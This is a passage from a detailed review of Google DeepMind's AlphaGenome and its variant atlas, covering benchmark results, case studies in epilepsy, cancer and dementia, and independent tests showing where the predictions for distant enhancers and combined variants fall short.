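| Changing the protein | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star) |

A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score the share of harmful variants in the category. That share differs from row to row, so the two models' scores can be compared within a row but not across rows. GPN-Star learns from the genomes of many species, while CADD combines many kinds of evidence, much as AVI does.

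AVI's lead in introns is very large. Most of the harmful intron variants that doctors know about disrupt splicing, which AlphaGenome predicts directly and GPN-Star doesn't. A specialised splicing model would be a more demanding comparison for that row. The small lead for protein-changing variants is also unsurprising, since AlphaMissense and conservation already covered these well.

ClinVar is only a partly independent test of AVI, because the experts who classify its variants consider population frequency and conservation, which AVI also uses. Switzerland Omics notes that this overlap can remain even after the developers remove the test variants from the training data.

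Laboratory measurements avoid that problem. In saturation genome editing, researchers make nearly every possible letter change in a stretch of DNA inside living cells and measure the effects. DeepMind compared several scores with ten such experiments that it had kept out of training, and AVI correlated best with the measured effects in eight of them.

The most practical test used patients from the GREGoR Consortium, a group of laboratories that study unexplained rare genetic disorders. Researchers had already identified the variant responsible for each patient's disorder. AVI ranked that variant among the patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD. A geneticist who checked only AVI's top 50 would still miss the variant in about seven cases out of ten. In practice, geneticists would also use the patient's symptoms and family history to shorten the list.

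### A variant that blood tests couldn't explain

DeepMind's collaborators carried out the first studies with the Atlas. Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute and their colleagues used AVI to re-examine GREGoR's unsolved cases. In one patient with epileptic encephalopathy, a severe epilepsy that impairs brain function, AVI pointed to a variant in the gene DNM1. Nerve cells need this gene to send signals, and geneticists had already linked it to the disease.

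Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's score. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false cutting point in a version of the gene's RNA found only in the brain. The cell would then keep 39 extra letters of RNA and add 13 amino acids to the protein. Researchers had earlier sequenced RNA from the patient's blood, but the result was inconclusive because blood cells make very little of that part of the RNA.

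To check the prediction, the team tested 796 variants of a 265-letter stretch of DNM1 in five cell lines. A stretch that long has 795 possible single-letter changes, so the experiment covered practically all of them. For each variant, they measured how often the cells used the alternative cutting point. The patient's variant had the predicted effect, as did some of its neighbours. It is now labelled "likely pathogenic", a term geneticists generally use when they are at least 90% sure that a variant causes disease.

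AlphaGenome was very good at identifying which of the 796 variants altered splicing, scoring 0.943 on the same kind of scale as the ClinVar tests. SpliceAI scored 0.940 and Pangolin 0.939, so the older tools would have been just as useful for interpreting this stretch of DNA. AVI probably helped by moving the variant up a long list so that someone looked at it.

The cell experiments confirm the change in splicing but don't show that the longer protein causes seizures. That conclusion depends on what geneticists already knew about DNM1 and on the patient's symptoms. In its shorter announcement, Google DeepMind calls the prediction "crucial supporting evidence", which is fairer than Agentpedia's remark that a browser had solved the case.

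### Rare variants in 54,000 people

Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the Atlas to study populations instead of patients. He looked for rare non-coding variants that affect the levels of 2,028 proteins in the blood of up to 54,189 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study.

A variant that occurs in fewer than one in a thousand copies of the genome has too few carriers to be tested reliably on its own. Geneticists therefore group the rare variants near a gene and test whether they together affect the level of the protein. The simplest test, called a burden test, adds up the variants as if they all changed the protein level in the same direction. Other tests allow for opposite effects or for groups in which only a few variants matter. Variants with no effect weaken all of these tests, because their carriers have ordinary protein levels.

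Hawkes kept only the variants that AlphaGenome or AVI ranked in the top 1%, then ran the same established tests. His results for PLA2G7, a gene DeepMind describes as linked to ageing, show how much the choice of variants matters.

| Variants near PLA2G7 | Number in the group | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| All rare variants in the region | 526 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Those selected by JARVIS, an older score | 33 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
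| Top 1% by AVI | 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The P-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the variants had no effect. The study ran so many tests that the first P-value, though tiny, wasn't low enough to be significant. In a burden test, AVI's four variants lowered the protein level by 1.73 standard deviations, which would put a typical carrier below about 96% of participants. JARVIS had already removed most of the harmless variants, so AVI improved on an existing approach.

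Across all the proteins, Hawkes found 22% more associations between groups of rare non-coding variants and protein levels when he filtered by the Atlas than when he ran the same analysis without it. This comparison counts only associations that remained after he accounted for others nearby. After he also removed the influence of individual variants already known to affect protein levels, 241 associations were left, of which 177 came from groups that the Atlas had helped to define.

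This is good evidence that the Atlas helps find variants that matter. As Switzerland Omics argues, it doesn't test the molecular explanation for any one of them, because a group of variants can produce a strong association even if AlphaGenome is wrong about the cell type or mechanism. AVI also includes conservation and protein damage, so its results can't be attributed to AlphaGenome alone.

Hawkes also searched hundreds of millions of non-coding variants for links to body mass index, again keeping the top 1%, and identified 19 regions. Google DeepMind presents these as leads for further research. It doesn't say how many regions an unfiltered search would have found, so readers can't tell how much the Atlas helped.

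Neither Google DeepMind nor the University of Exeter reports that anyone has repeated the protein or body-mass results in a different group of people. A natural place to repeat the body-mass results would be All of Us, an American health study with genomes and medical records from a more diverse population than the UK Biobank's. If most of the 19 regions replicated there, they would be worth the much slower work of finding the genes involved.

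### A catalogue of DNA motifs

The Atlas includes more than 2,500 motifs, which are short patterns of letters that recur across the genome. Transcription factors attach to many of them. DeepMind found the motifs with in silico mutagenesis, the method that revealed the MYB site near TAL1. Because every possible change had already been scored, DeepMind could search the whole genome for groups of important letters and map where each pattern occurs.

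Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research in Kansas City used the catalogue to sort transcription factors by what they do in different cell types. Some only make DNA more or less accessible, while others also turn genes on or off. The researchers could pick out repressors that leave the DNA accessible but keep the gene from switching on. A laboratory that measured only accessibility could easily mistake a site bound by one of these repressors for an active one.

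The Atlas team checked three transcription factors with ChIP-nexus, a method that shows where a protein sits on DNA with nearly single-base precision. The team found the proteins at predicted sites, including some they occupy only in certain cell types. Three is a small sample, and Zeitlinger told Kahn that four decades of experiments had validated only a tiny share of the predicted motifs. Most of the catalogue therefore consists of candidates for researchers to test.

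### What a single-letter atlas leaves out

The most obvious gap in the Atlas is insertions and deletions. DeepMind scored more than 100 million of them, but only those that population studies such as the UK Biobank and All of Us had already found. It couldn't include them all, because there are about 1.4 million ways to insert ten letters or fewer at a single position. The TAL1 insertions arise in leukaemia patients' tumours, so population databases very probably don't contain them, and a researcher who found one would need the live model to score it. The Atlas also lacks larger rearrangements of DNA.

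Combinations of variants are harder to assess because DeepMind changed one letter at a time in the reference genome. Everyone's DNA differs from the reference at millions of places, and one variant can alter the effect of another. For example, the letters around the TAL1 mutation were predicted to affect the gene only when the mutation was present, so someone who looked them up in the Atlas would wrongly conclude that they could never affect TAL1.

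Computing every pair of changes isn't realistic. Even for letters no more than 500 apart, there are about 1,500 times as many pairs as single changes, and computing them at one second each would take over 400,000 years. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) also lists combined effects in personal genomes among the underlying model's limitations, so running the live model on a person's full sequence may not solve the problem either.

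One alternative is to train a model on combinations of variants that real people carry. Biohub's *Genomics research for all* describes VariantFormer, a model that learned from about 21,000 RNA samples from 2,330 donors, with each sample paired with the donor's own genome. AlphaGenome instead learned from averages across donors. However, the 2,330 people carry only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

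Outside geneticists have been positive about the Atlas but cautious about its predictions. Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute in London called it "a great resource" in Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*. The article describes him as uninvolved, but DeepMind's announcement thanks him among those who gave technical support and feedback. Martin Kircher of the Max Delbrück Centre in Berlin, who helped develop CADD, told *Nature* that AVI won't replace experiments or the assessment of individual cases.

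Žiga Avsec told Kahn that AlphaGenome works well for variants that affect splicing or promoters but can miss those in enhancers. The paper adds that the model has trouble with indirect effects, such as when a variant changes the amount of one transcription factor and so changes the activity of genes elsewhere in the genome. AVI has the same weaknesses, so a low score is weaker evidence that a variant has little effect if the variant is in an enhancer than if it is beside a splice site.

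Switzerland Omics proposes a more demanding test. Researchers would record AlphaGenome's predictions for many variants with unknown effects, then make those changes in suitable cells. They would check the direction, size and cell type of each effect, not just whether there is one. The DNM1 experiment made such measurements, but only for one short stretch of one gene and only for splicing, which AlphaGenome already predicts well. Repeating it for a few hundred enhancers would show much more clearly how far to trust the other 9 billion entries.

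## What cancer and brain researchers reported

Cancer and brain researchers outside DeepMind have mostly used AlphaGenome to add detail to findings they had already made by other methods. Few such studies exist in either field. In one on bowel cancer, laboratory tests of two variants that AlphaGenome had scored found no effect. The DNM1 epilepsy variant, which DeepMind's collaborators found with the Atlas, is still the strongest case of a prediction leading to a confirmed result.

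### What the first named users said

DeepMind's June 2025 announcement quoted two outside scientists. Caleb Lareau of Memorial Sloan Kettering called the model "a milestone for the field" because it combines long input, single-letter detail and high accuracy across many tasks. In the comment that Avsec and colleagues printed, Lareau discussed the model's design and test results but did not mention any work his laboratory had done with it. Marc Mansour of University College London (UCL) expected the model to help researchers work out which non-coding variants matter in diseases like cancer, especially when there are many to check.

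Seven months later, Mansour told The New York Times (2026) that he was now using AlphaGenome in his cancer research but still had to test its results in the laboratory, and that its predictions get weaker with distance from a gene. He had spent years uncovering the TAL1 leukaemia mutations by experiment, and when DeepMind showed him AlphaGenome's predictions for them, he found the predictions "quite mind-blowing".

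Few people are better placed than Mansour to judge whether the TAL1 predictions are right. But the model was reproducing a result he had already published, and the article doesn't describe any new finding from his later work with it. Given his warning about distance, the TAL1 success also may not extend to enhancers that are much further from their genes than those mutations are from TAL1.

Other scientists gave the newspaper their opinions of the model but reported no research with it. Mark Gerstein of Yale said he would probably add it to his toolbox. Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins saw "no value" in such models at present, partly because biologists still disagree about which splice sites in the human genome are real, and a model trained on a flawed catalogue will learn the catalogue's mistakes.

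The early claims about brain research are less specific. Pushmeet Kohli listed neurodegenerative disease among the subjects users were studying, but in Newswav's report he names only one institution, UCL, and no brain scientist or project. In the same report, DeepMind's Natasha Latysheva said the model could help distinguish the few "driver" mutations that contribute to cancer from the many harmless "passengers" a tumour can carry.

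### Four genes linked to bowel cancer

The most thoroughly tested cancer study, *From Germline Variants to Tumor Outcome*, is about inherited risk rather than tumour mutations. Researchers in Guangzhou and elsewhere looked for genes that affect a person's chance of developing bowel cancer, starting with genetic data from about 73,000 people with the disease and 112,000 without it.

The team used two statistical methods to choose the genes. One estimated which genes' expression affects cancer risk. The other tested whether a single variant probably explains both the risk and the change in expression. Four genes passed both tests: SMAD9, MAP3K2, FADS1 and ACTR1B. The researchers used AlphaGenome only after choosing the genes, scoring one variant for each gene to see how it might act.

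The researchers counted how many predictions had a quantile score above 0.90 or below −0.90. They also used a reporter assay, which measures how strongly a DNA fragment activates an artificial gene, to compare the two versions of a variant near each gene.

| Gene | RNA predictions past the cut-off | Tracks for where RNA starts past the cut-off | Reporter assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADS1 | 13.5% | 51.8% | Effect, but for a different variant |
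| MAP3K2 | 12.8% | 18.9% | No effect |
| ACTR1B | 7.0% | 3.5% | No effect |
| SMAD9 | 4.5% | Very few | Effect, but for a different variant |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the average common variant would pass a cut-off of 0.90 on about 10% of its tracks. The ACTR1B variant is below that 10% average for all four kinds of measurement the team counted, although the paper describes its predicted effects as broad. The FADS1 and MAP3K2 variants are only slightly above the average for RNA. Only the FADS1 result for where RNA starts is far above it, but many of those tracks are so similar that they tend to pass or fail together.

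MAP3K2 is the clearest case in which experiments did not support AlphaGenome's prediction. The model predicted that the variant would reduce RNA along the gene. The researchers tested the same variant and found no difference in reporter activity in any of three cell lines. In cells that carry both versions of the gene, each version produced close to half of the RNA, as was also true for ACTR1B.

AlphaGenome's prediction for the MAP3K2 variant may still have been partly right. The variant's largest accessibility score was 0.123, the highest of the four variants, but by AlphaGenome's usual formula that is a change of only about 9%, which an assay with three repeats could easily miss. The team also made its predictions for colon tissue but ran its experiments in cell lines. A neighbouring variant might instead explain the link between MAP3K2 and cancer. That would keep the gene as a candidate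 but would not support AlphaGenome's prediction for this variant.

SMAD9 had the best laboratory support, although its variant had the weakest RNA predictions. One version of the variant reduced reporter activity by about 30% in two bowel cancer cell lines, and the gene copy carrying that version produced only 40–44% of the RNA. The variant tested at FADS1 clearly affected RNA, but protein levels across four cell lines changed in the opposite direction.

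The experiments supported two genes that the statistical analysis had identified, but they neither confirmed nor refuted AlphaGenome's predictions, because the model had scored other variants at those genes. Someone using the model to choose a gene for follow-up would probably have picked FADS1 or MAP3K2 first and SMAD9 last.

### Recovering a known effect in myeloma

*Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* covers multiple myeloma, a cancer of immune cells in the bone marrow. In earlier experiments, researchers had removed the gene for the transcription factor C/EBPβ from a myeloma cell line. Levels of H3K27ac, a mark of activity, then fell at some of the enhancers that respond to dexamethasone, a steroid used to treat the disease. One of the clearest examples was an enhancer near the gene TSC22D3.

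The new study tests whether AlphaGenome can predict that effect from the DNA sequence. The researchers removed the transcription factor's binding pattern from a digital copy of the sequence and compared the model's predictions before and after. AlphaGenome has no tracks for RPMI 8226, the cell line in the original experiments, so they used MM.1S, a related myeloma line.

The researchers looked mainly for agreement in direction, because the computer experiment deleted one binding pattern, which affects a single site, while the laboratory experiment removed the protein, which changes gene activity throughout the cell. This test is reasonable but easy to pass. C/EBPβ activates this enhancer, so almost any model that recognises its binding pattern should predict a fall when the pattern is deleted. The researchers also knew the answer in advance, as in the TAL1 analysis.

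Some cancer papers mention AlphaGenome only as a new development. *Computational and experimental strategies for functional validation of non-coding variants*, a review of pancreatic cancer research, introduces it in a survey of AI methods.

None of these papers does what Latysheva proposed, which is to sort through a patient's tumour mutations and find an unknown driver.

### Dementia variants with small predicted effects

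Most of the published brain research that uses AlphaGenome is about dementia. In *The shared genetic architecture of the TDP‐43 spectrum*, Patel, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied brain diseases in which a protein called TDP-43 forms clumps. These include many cases of frontotemporal dementia, which changes personality, behaviour and language. The researchers combined earlier genetic studies and found three regions of the genome associated with these diseases, one of which contains the gene TMEM106B.

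AlphaGenome might be able to help identify which variant in this region is responsible. As many as 104 variants there are so often inherited together that statistics can barely separate them. In one analysis, the leading candidate had only a 23% probability of being the one responsible. In another, a variant 24 letters away led with 20%.

The researchers used AlphaGenome to predict what the variants do in brain tissue, choosing tracks by searching for words such as "cortex" and "astrocyte" (a type of support cell in the brain). For the two leading variants, the model predicted slightly more accessible DNA in motor neurons and in cells that line the brain's blood vessels. It also predicted less H3K27ac in astrocytes and the spinal cord, which would suggest a weaker enhancer. The team interprets these results to mean that the variants may reduce TMEM106B expression in the brain's support cells.

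The evidence for this is weak. In the published chart, the predictions for the two versions of each variant largely overlap, and Patel and colleagues call the differences modest. The signals also conflict, because active enhancers usually have both accessible DNA and more H3K27ac. By contrast, the predicted changes for the TAL1 mutation all fitted the same explanation.

Measurements from individual brain cells gave only limited support. In astrocytes, the two variants tended to occur with lower TMEM106B expression, but the P-values of 0.057 and 0.093 missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. In oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres, the two variants had P-values of about 0.015 and 0.017, but a third variant in the region had a much stronger association, with a P-value below 0.0001.

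The team didn't test the predictions in the laboratory, though it says such tests are essential. Its main finding, that TMEM106B is associated with several of these diseases, doesn't depend on AlphaGenome. The model's predictions suggested which cells to study but didn't identify the responsible variant.

A more demanding analysis would score all 104 linked variants, which would take only minutes through the API, and check whether any stand out. Earlier experiments showed that the harmful version of a variant called rs1990620 attracts CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA, and increases TMEM106B expression. If AlphaGenome ranked that variant near the top for CTCF binding, its other predictions for the region would be more believable.

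### Where the model and the experiment disagreed about tau

Another protein, tau, forms tangles in Alzheimer's disease and some other dementias. Drug developers are trying to reduce tau, so they want to know what controls its gene, MAPT. In *Promoter mutagenesis and a massively parallel reporter screen of the MAPT locus*, Hauser, Limbo and colleagues (2026) tested every possible single-letter change in a 2,000-letter stretch of DNA around the gene's promoter.

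The researchers put each of the 6,000 changes into a short DNA fragment and measured the fragment's activity in human neurons grown from stem cells. They found that 391 changes altered activity, with about half increasing it and half decreasing it. They then ran the same changes through AlphaGenome and PromoterAI, a model that specialises in promoters.

The measurements and both models agreed best at a site of about 26 letters, where any substitution reduced activity in neurons. The letters there match the binding patterns of three transcription factors, EGR2, ZBTB14 and TCFL5, and have changed little during evolution. AlphaGenome's agreement makes it more likely that the site controls MAPT and that the measured effect isn't an artifact of the reporter assay. We still can't tell from this which protein binds there, and earlier experiments that reduced EGR2 in other kinds of cell didn't change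 the amount of tau.

The worst disagreement was at a seven-letter site on the boundary between the first exon and the first intron. Any substitution there increased activity in the reporter assay, but both models predicted a large fall in MAPT expression. The models may well be right, because a reporter assay can miss changes that disrupt splicing of the real gene's RNA. SpliceAI predicts that these substitutions have that effect, which Hauser and colleagues give as the reason for the mismatch.

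This may be AlphaGenome's most useful contribution to any of these dementia studies. Researchers who looked only at the assay could have concluded that the changes increase tau, when they may reduce it. Researchers could find out which is true by editing one of the seven letters in living neurons and measuring the MAPT RNA.

The two models' scores correlated only weakly overall, at 0.153. With thousands of variants, even a correlation this weak is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak for one model to replace the other. The team added AlphaGenome to the study after taking the measurements, so they didn't use it to decide what to test.

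### Autism, epilepsy and other brain disorders

PubMed searches turn up no study that uses AlphaGenome to interpret patients' variants in autism, motor neurone disease or psychiatric disorders, though some may exist as preprints or in journals that PubMed doesn't cover. The DNM1 case is the only clear example for epilepsy.

In *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured 38,684 variants in human neurons and compared their own predictions with those of existing models, including AlphaGenome. More than half of the genes they studied are linked to neurological or psychiatric conditions, mainly autism. The variants came from a database of the general population, so the study isn't about the causes of particular patients' conditions.

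Only 2.6% of the variants had a detectable effect, which shows why researchers want a good filter. Salomon and colleagues chose 85% of their rare variants because Enformer, AlphaGenome's predecessor, predicted an effect, and selected the rest at random. Yet rare variants were about as likely as common ones to change activity, and the team also checked its main results on the randomly chosen variants. Enformer's filter therefore seems to have added little in this experiment. AlphaGenome is more accurate than Enformer, but it might not have done much better here.

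The result also matters for people who use the Atlas, because DeepMind trained the AVI score to separate rare variants from common ones. In this assay, a variant's rarity was a poor predictor of whether it changed gene activity. This doesn't undermine the score as a guide to harm, because a variant can change gene activity without harming anyone. But someone who wants to know whether a variant affects a gene in neurons has reason to look at the predictions behind the AVI score as well as the score itself.

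*Targeted antisense oligonucleotide mediated exon skipping therapies for a recurrent CEP290 mutation* examines short synthetic molecules that make cells skip a piece of the RNA from CEP290, a gene whose faults can affect the brain, eyes and kidneys. The researchers used AlphaGenome to predict how one known mutation affects RNA and splicing. They selected tracks for the kidney, the eye and the cerebellum, a part of the brain, then averaged the kidney tracks.

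The researchers in this study report that they sent requests to the API from a Python program on their own computer. The bowel cancer and TDP-43 teams name AlphaGenome in their methods sections but don't say whether they used the API or the downloaded weights. That detail matters more now that the API also offers AlphaGenome 2, because anyone repeating an analysis needs to know which model produced the scores.

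### How much depended on AlphaGenome

A simple way to compare these uses is to ask what would be left of each finding without the model.

| Research | AlphaGenome's role | What would be left without it | Laboratory evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer risk | Supporting note | All four genes | No effect for the two scored variants that the team tested |
| TDP-43 diseases | Supporting note | The association with TMEM106B | None for the predictions |
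| Control of the tau gene | Second opinion on measurements | All the measured effects | Best agreement at a binding site, worst at a splice boundary |
| Myeloma enhancer | Reproducing a known effect | The original finding | Earlier removal of C/EBPβ |
| TAL1 in leukaemia | Reproducing a known effect | The original finding | Earlier experiments |
| DNM1 in epilepsy | Filter and source of the hypothesis | An unsolved case with an inconclusive blood test | Cell experiments confirmed the splicing change |

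Using AlphaGenome's predictions as supporting evidence is the easiest use to publish, but it is also the hardest to learn from. If the model predicts an effect, that adds evidence to the paper. If it doesn't, the researchers can reasonably say that the model may lack the right cell type. The bowel cancer study is more informative than most because the team tested its candidates and published the negative results.

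None of the cancer papers used AlphaGenome to narrow a long list of variants to a few worth testing. A study from another field suggests how that might work. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* includes 166 variants in active stretches of DNA, 29 of which changed activity in a reporter assay. AlphaGenome predicted at least one extreme change, with a quantile score above 0.99 or below -0.99, for 82 of the 166.

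If the researchers had tested only those 82 variants, they would have halved their work and found 18 of the 29 that mattered. Testing 82 variants at random would have found about 14, and a difference of about four could easily be due to chance. Selecting variants that have an extreme score on any track is a crude rule, though, and a researcher who chose a few relevant tracks in advance might do better.

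The DNM1 case is the only one in the table in which AlphaGenome both helped to find a variant and supplied an explanation that experiments then confirmed. The nearest example from researchers independent of DeepMind comes from outside cancer and brain research. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* used the 2025 preview, through a Colab notebook, to study a blood-group gene. The researchers made predictions for K562, a cell line in which the gene is active, and followed them with laboratory tests. Cancer researchers could use the same approach, since K562 comes from a leukaemia. It is harder for brain researchers, who often have to grow neurons from stem cells before they can test anything.

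## Where the predictions fail in outside tests

Outside tests mostly support AlphaGenome's splicing predictions, but show that it is much less reliable for enhancers far from their genes and for effects that occur in only some cell types. DeepMind didn't design it to predict the combined effect of the millions of variants in one person's genome, and related research suggests that this ability will be hard to add. AlphaGenome 2 is better at telling cell types apart, but the published evidence for that comes from DeepMind.

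### Verdicts from outside experts

The largest outside test is also the hardest to assess. Ben Lehner, who heads generative and synthetic genomics at the Wellcome Sanger Institute near Cambridge, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026) that the institute had tested AlphaGenome with over half a million new experiments and that the model did "perform very well". He gave no score there and didn't say what the experiments measured.

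The number probably counts DNA sequences or variants, since a laboratory can measure many thousands of them in one pooled experiment. If the data were new, AlphaGenome couldn't have been trained on them, so the test would be fair. But without a score, "very well" could mean better than Borzoi or only better than chance. Lehner also declared some research funding from DeepMind and a small collaboration with the company.

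He added that the model is "far from perfect". eWeek's *Google DeepMind AI Model Reads DNA's Recipe for Life* (2026) reports that he told the BBC that AlphaGenome struggles when a control region is more than 100,000 letters from its gene, and that it needs to get better at predicting how the same DNA behaves in different tissues.

Peter Koo of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved in the project, told The New York Times that AlphaGenome was "an engineering marvel" but only one step on a long road. In a later, more specific assessment, Koo, Murphy and their colleagues listed rigorous testing against experiments on distant control regions as part of the work still to be done.

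David Kelley called AlphaGenome "incremental but real progress" in Scientific American's *Google DeepMind unleashes new AI to investigate DNA’s ‘dark matter’*. He has commercial reasons to praise it, because he works for Calico Life Sciences, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. He had also collaborated with AlphaGenome's developers on an earlier model. But his group built Borzoi, which AlphaGenome had to beat in many of DeepMind's tests, so he has professional reasons to be critical too.

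### Measured variants in human neurons

The reporter assay by Salomon and colleagues is much more detailed. The team made 38,968 comparisons in human neurons, each between two versions of a DNA fragment, and 1,018 of them showed an effect. They then checked whether AlphaGenome and other models scored those 1,018 higher than the rest. In this table, 0.5 means a model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it separated the two groups perfectly.

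| Variants | AlphaGenome | chromBPNet, trained on the same kind of neuron | AlphaGenome's encoder, fine-tuned on this assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57–0.58 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| In fragments that clearly raised or lowered activity | 0.61–0.62 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

AlphaGenome did little better than chance and about as well as Enformer, its five-year-old predecessor. CADD, which isn't specific to gene regulation, scored 0.52. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, about 3.4% of the variants AlphaGenome selected had an effect, compared with 2.6% of variants selected at random. The figure was 6.4% for chromBPNet, a smaller model that predicts DNA accessibility, and 27% for the fine-tuned encoder.

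The way the team scored the variants probably explains part of this. For the main comparison, they averaged the size of AlphaGenome's predicted changes over 11 kinds of measurement and all its cell types. If a variant matters only in neurons, averaging in hundreds of tracks from blood, liver and skin dilutes its predicted effect. A researcher who chose neuron tracks in advance might get a better result. The assay also used fragments of only 270 letters, so AlphaGenome's long input could not help.

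AlphaGenome did better where the DNA was already active. Among variants in the fragments with clear effects of their own, its score rose from about 0.55 in the least active quarter to about 0.72 in the most active. It is presumably easier to recognise when a change breaks a working control region than when it creates a new one.

The fine-tuned version had an unfair advantage because it trained on other variants from the same assay in the same cells. But the team kept AlphaGenome's encoder fixed and trained only the parts of the model that come after it, so the encoder must already detect many of the DNA patterns that matter in neurons, even though the standard scores reflect them poorly here. A laboratory with a few thousand measurements of its own could gain a lot by fine-tuning the model on them before paying for a few thousand more.

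### Enhancers far from the gene

AlphaGenome takes in a million letters of DNA but seems to make too little use of the distant ones. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a preprint by a single author unaffiliated with DeepMind, compares AlphaGenome's expression scores with measurements of 20,549 single-letter changes. Martin Kircher and colleagues published these measurements in 2019, using reporter assays of 15 promoters and enhancers.

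For each promoter or enhancer, the author measured how widely the predicted effects varied, using

spread = 1.4826 × median of |s − m|

where s is the score of each variant and m is the median score. The factor 1.4826 makes the result equal to the standard deviation when scores follow a bell curve. The author did the same for the laboratory measurements and divided the predicted spread by the measured one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two spreads match. The table shows seven of the 15.

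| Target gene | Distance from gene's start (letters) | Predicted spread | Measured spread | Ratio | Correlation between prediction and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBB | 47 | 0.687 | 0.119 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| TERT | 65 | 0.300 | 0.252 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| PKLR | 191 | 0.260 | 0.267 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| RET | 9,710 | 0.033 | 0.074 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| BCL11A | 58,414 | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
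| SORT1 | 122,967 | 0.008 | 0.237 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| MYC | 335,101 | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

AlphaGenome's predictions varied too much near genes and far too little at a distance. The median ratio was 2.26 at the eight promoters, all within 500 letters of the gene's start, and 0.10 at the five enhancers more than 10,000 letters away.

Some of this pattern may come from the comparison itself. A reporter assay puts an enhancer beside an artificial gene, so the measured effect doesn't shrink with distance. On the chromosome, the real gene may have several other enhancers, so damage to one may matter less. The author also took the largest score from about 400 tracks for each variant, which probably inflated the spread at some promoters.

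The correlations are harder to explain away because they depend only on the ranking of the variants, not the size of the scores. The preprint concludes that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within one promoter or enhancer, but its results support this only for promoters. The median correlation is about 0.4 for the eight promoters and 0.13 for the seven control regions farther away. At the TCF7L2 enhancer, about 48,000 letters from the gene, the correlation is 0.02. Different cell types in the assay and the model could lower these correlations, but the expression score is still unlikely to help researchers much in choosing variants in a distant enhancer.

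The same raw score can also be large at one site and small at another. A score of 0.05 is about six times the usual spread of scores at the SORT1 enhancer but less than a tenth of the usual spread at the HBB promoter. When the author ranked all the variants together by raw score, AlphaGenome scored 0.56 at picking out those with measured effects, which is close to guessing. Adjusting each score for the local spread raised this to 0.59, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. Members of the AlphaGenome team have told users on its forum that they don't recommend any particular cut-off score.

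The famous cancer mutation C228T switches on TERT, a gene that helps tumour cells keep dividing. It had the largest measured effect of 777 changes in the gene's promoter in brain tumour cells, and AlphaGenome ranked it 14th. The preprint treats this as a failure, but whether it is one depends on how the predictions are used. AlphaGenome predicted the right direction of effect and put the mutation in the top 2%, so a laboratory that tested the 20 highest-ranked changes would have found it.

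For distant enhancers, the accessibility tracks may help. The author scored 4,800 other variants at various distances from 12 genes. Between the promoter and 100,000 letters away, the spread of the RNA scores fell about 25-fold, but the spread of the accessibility scores only halved. AlphaGenome can therefore predict that a variant changes an enhancer while predicting almost no change in the activity of the gene it controls. The user then needs other evidence to identify the gene, such as measurements of how the DNA folds.

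### Several genes, one high-scoring variant

Even a correct prediction of gene expression may not identify the gene that matters for a disease. In the *Nature* paper, DeepMind used the example of a variant in the SORT1 enhancer that is associated with LDL cholesterol. *Paper2Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that can run AlphaGenome and interpret the results. When asked about this variant, the agent chose SORT1 as the most likely cause, while DeepMind had emphasised CELSR2 and PSRC1.

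The variant's quantile score was 0.99982 for SORT1 and 0.99998 for both CELSR2 and PSRC1. All three scores are extreme, and the tiny differences between them don't show which gene affects cholesterol. Mouse experiments published in 2010 had already shown that SORT1 does. In liver samples from GTEx, the variant is also strongly associated with the expression of CELSR2 and PSRC1, so AlphaGenome may be right about all three genes. CELSR2 and PSRC1 are much closer to the variant than SORT1 is, so their higher scores are what one would expect if the model underestimates effects at a distance.

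The agent's answer isn't independent of DeepMind's analysis, because both use the same model. The study nevertheless presents it as independent evidence for re-examining a published conclusion. Reducing the expression of each gene separately in liver cells or mice would be a much better way to choose between them.

### Why the model misses effects

AlphaGenome misses real effects often enough to plan for. In the COVID-19 study, it missed 11 of the 29 variants that changed activity, even with a generous cut-off. One likely reason is that its training data didn't show what happens to a gene when one of its enhancers breaks. DNA letters close to a gene probably explain most of its average activity, so the model can do well in training without learning much about distant ones. Biologists also have little data to correct this. In the Broad Institute's *How massive datasets generated at Broad are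 powering the latest AI models*, a researcher points out that biologists have plenty of maps of where proteins bind to DNA, but no comparably large collection of experiments that change the DNA of human cells.

### Many variants in one person

Katherine Pollard of Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco considers AlphaGenome state of the art, but she told The New York Times that it is a long way from being ready for doctors to scan a patient's genome. The model predicts the effect of one mutation on one standard genome, while any two people differ at millions of positions. Pollard called working out the combined effect of all those differences "a much, much harder problem" and said it is the one that matters for health care.

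Adding up the individual scores won't solve the problem. Suppose one variant weakens an enhancer and another stops the gene's promoter from responding to that enhancer. A sum would count both effects, even though the second variant makes the first irrelevant.

In 2023, two university groups used Enformer to predict gene expression from people's own DNA and compared the results with measurements. For many genes, Enformer ranked people backwards, predicting the highest expression for those who had the lowest. One common variant often explains much of the difference in a gene's expression between people, so getting the direction of that variant's effect wrong can reverse the whole ranking. AlphaGenome predicts direction better than earlier models, but it still makes such mistakes.

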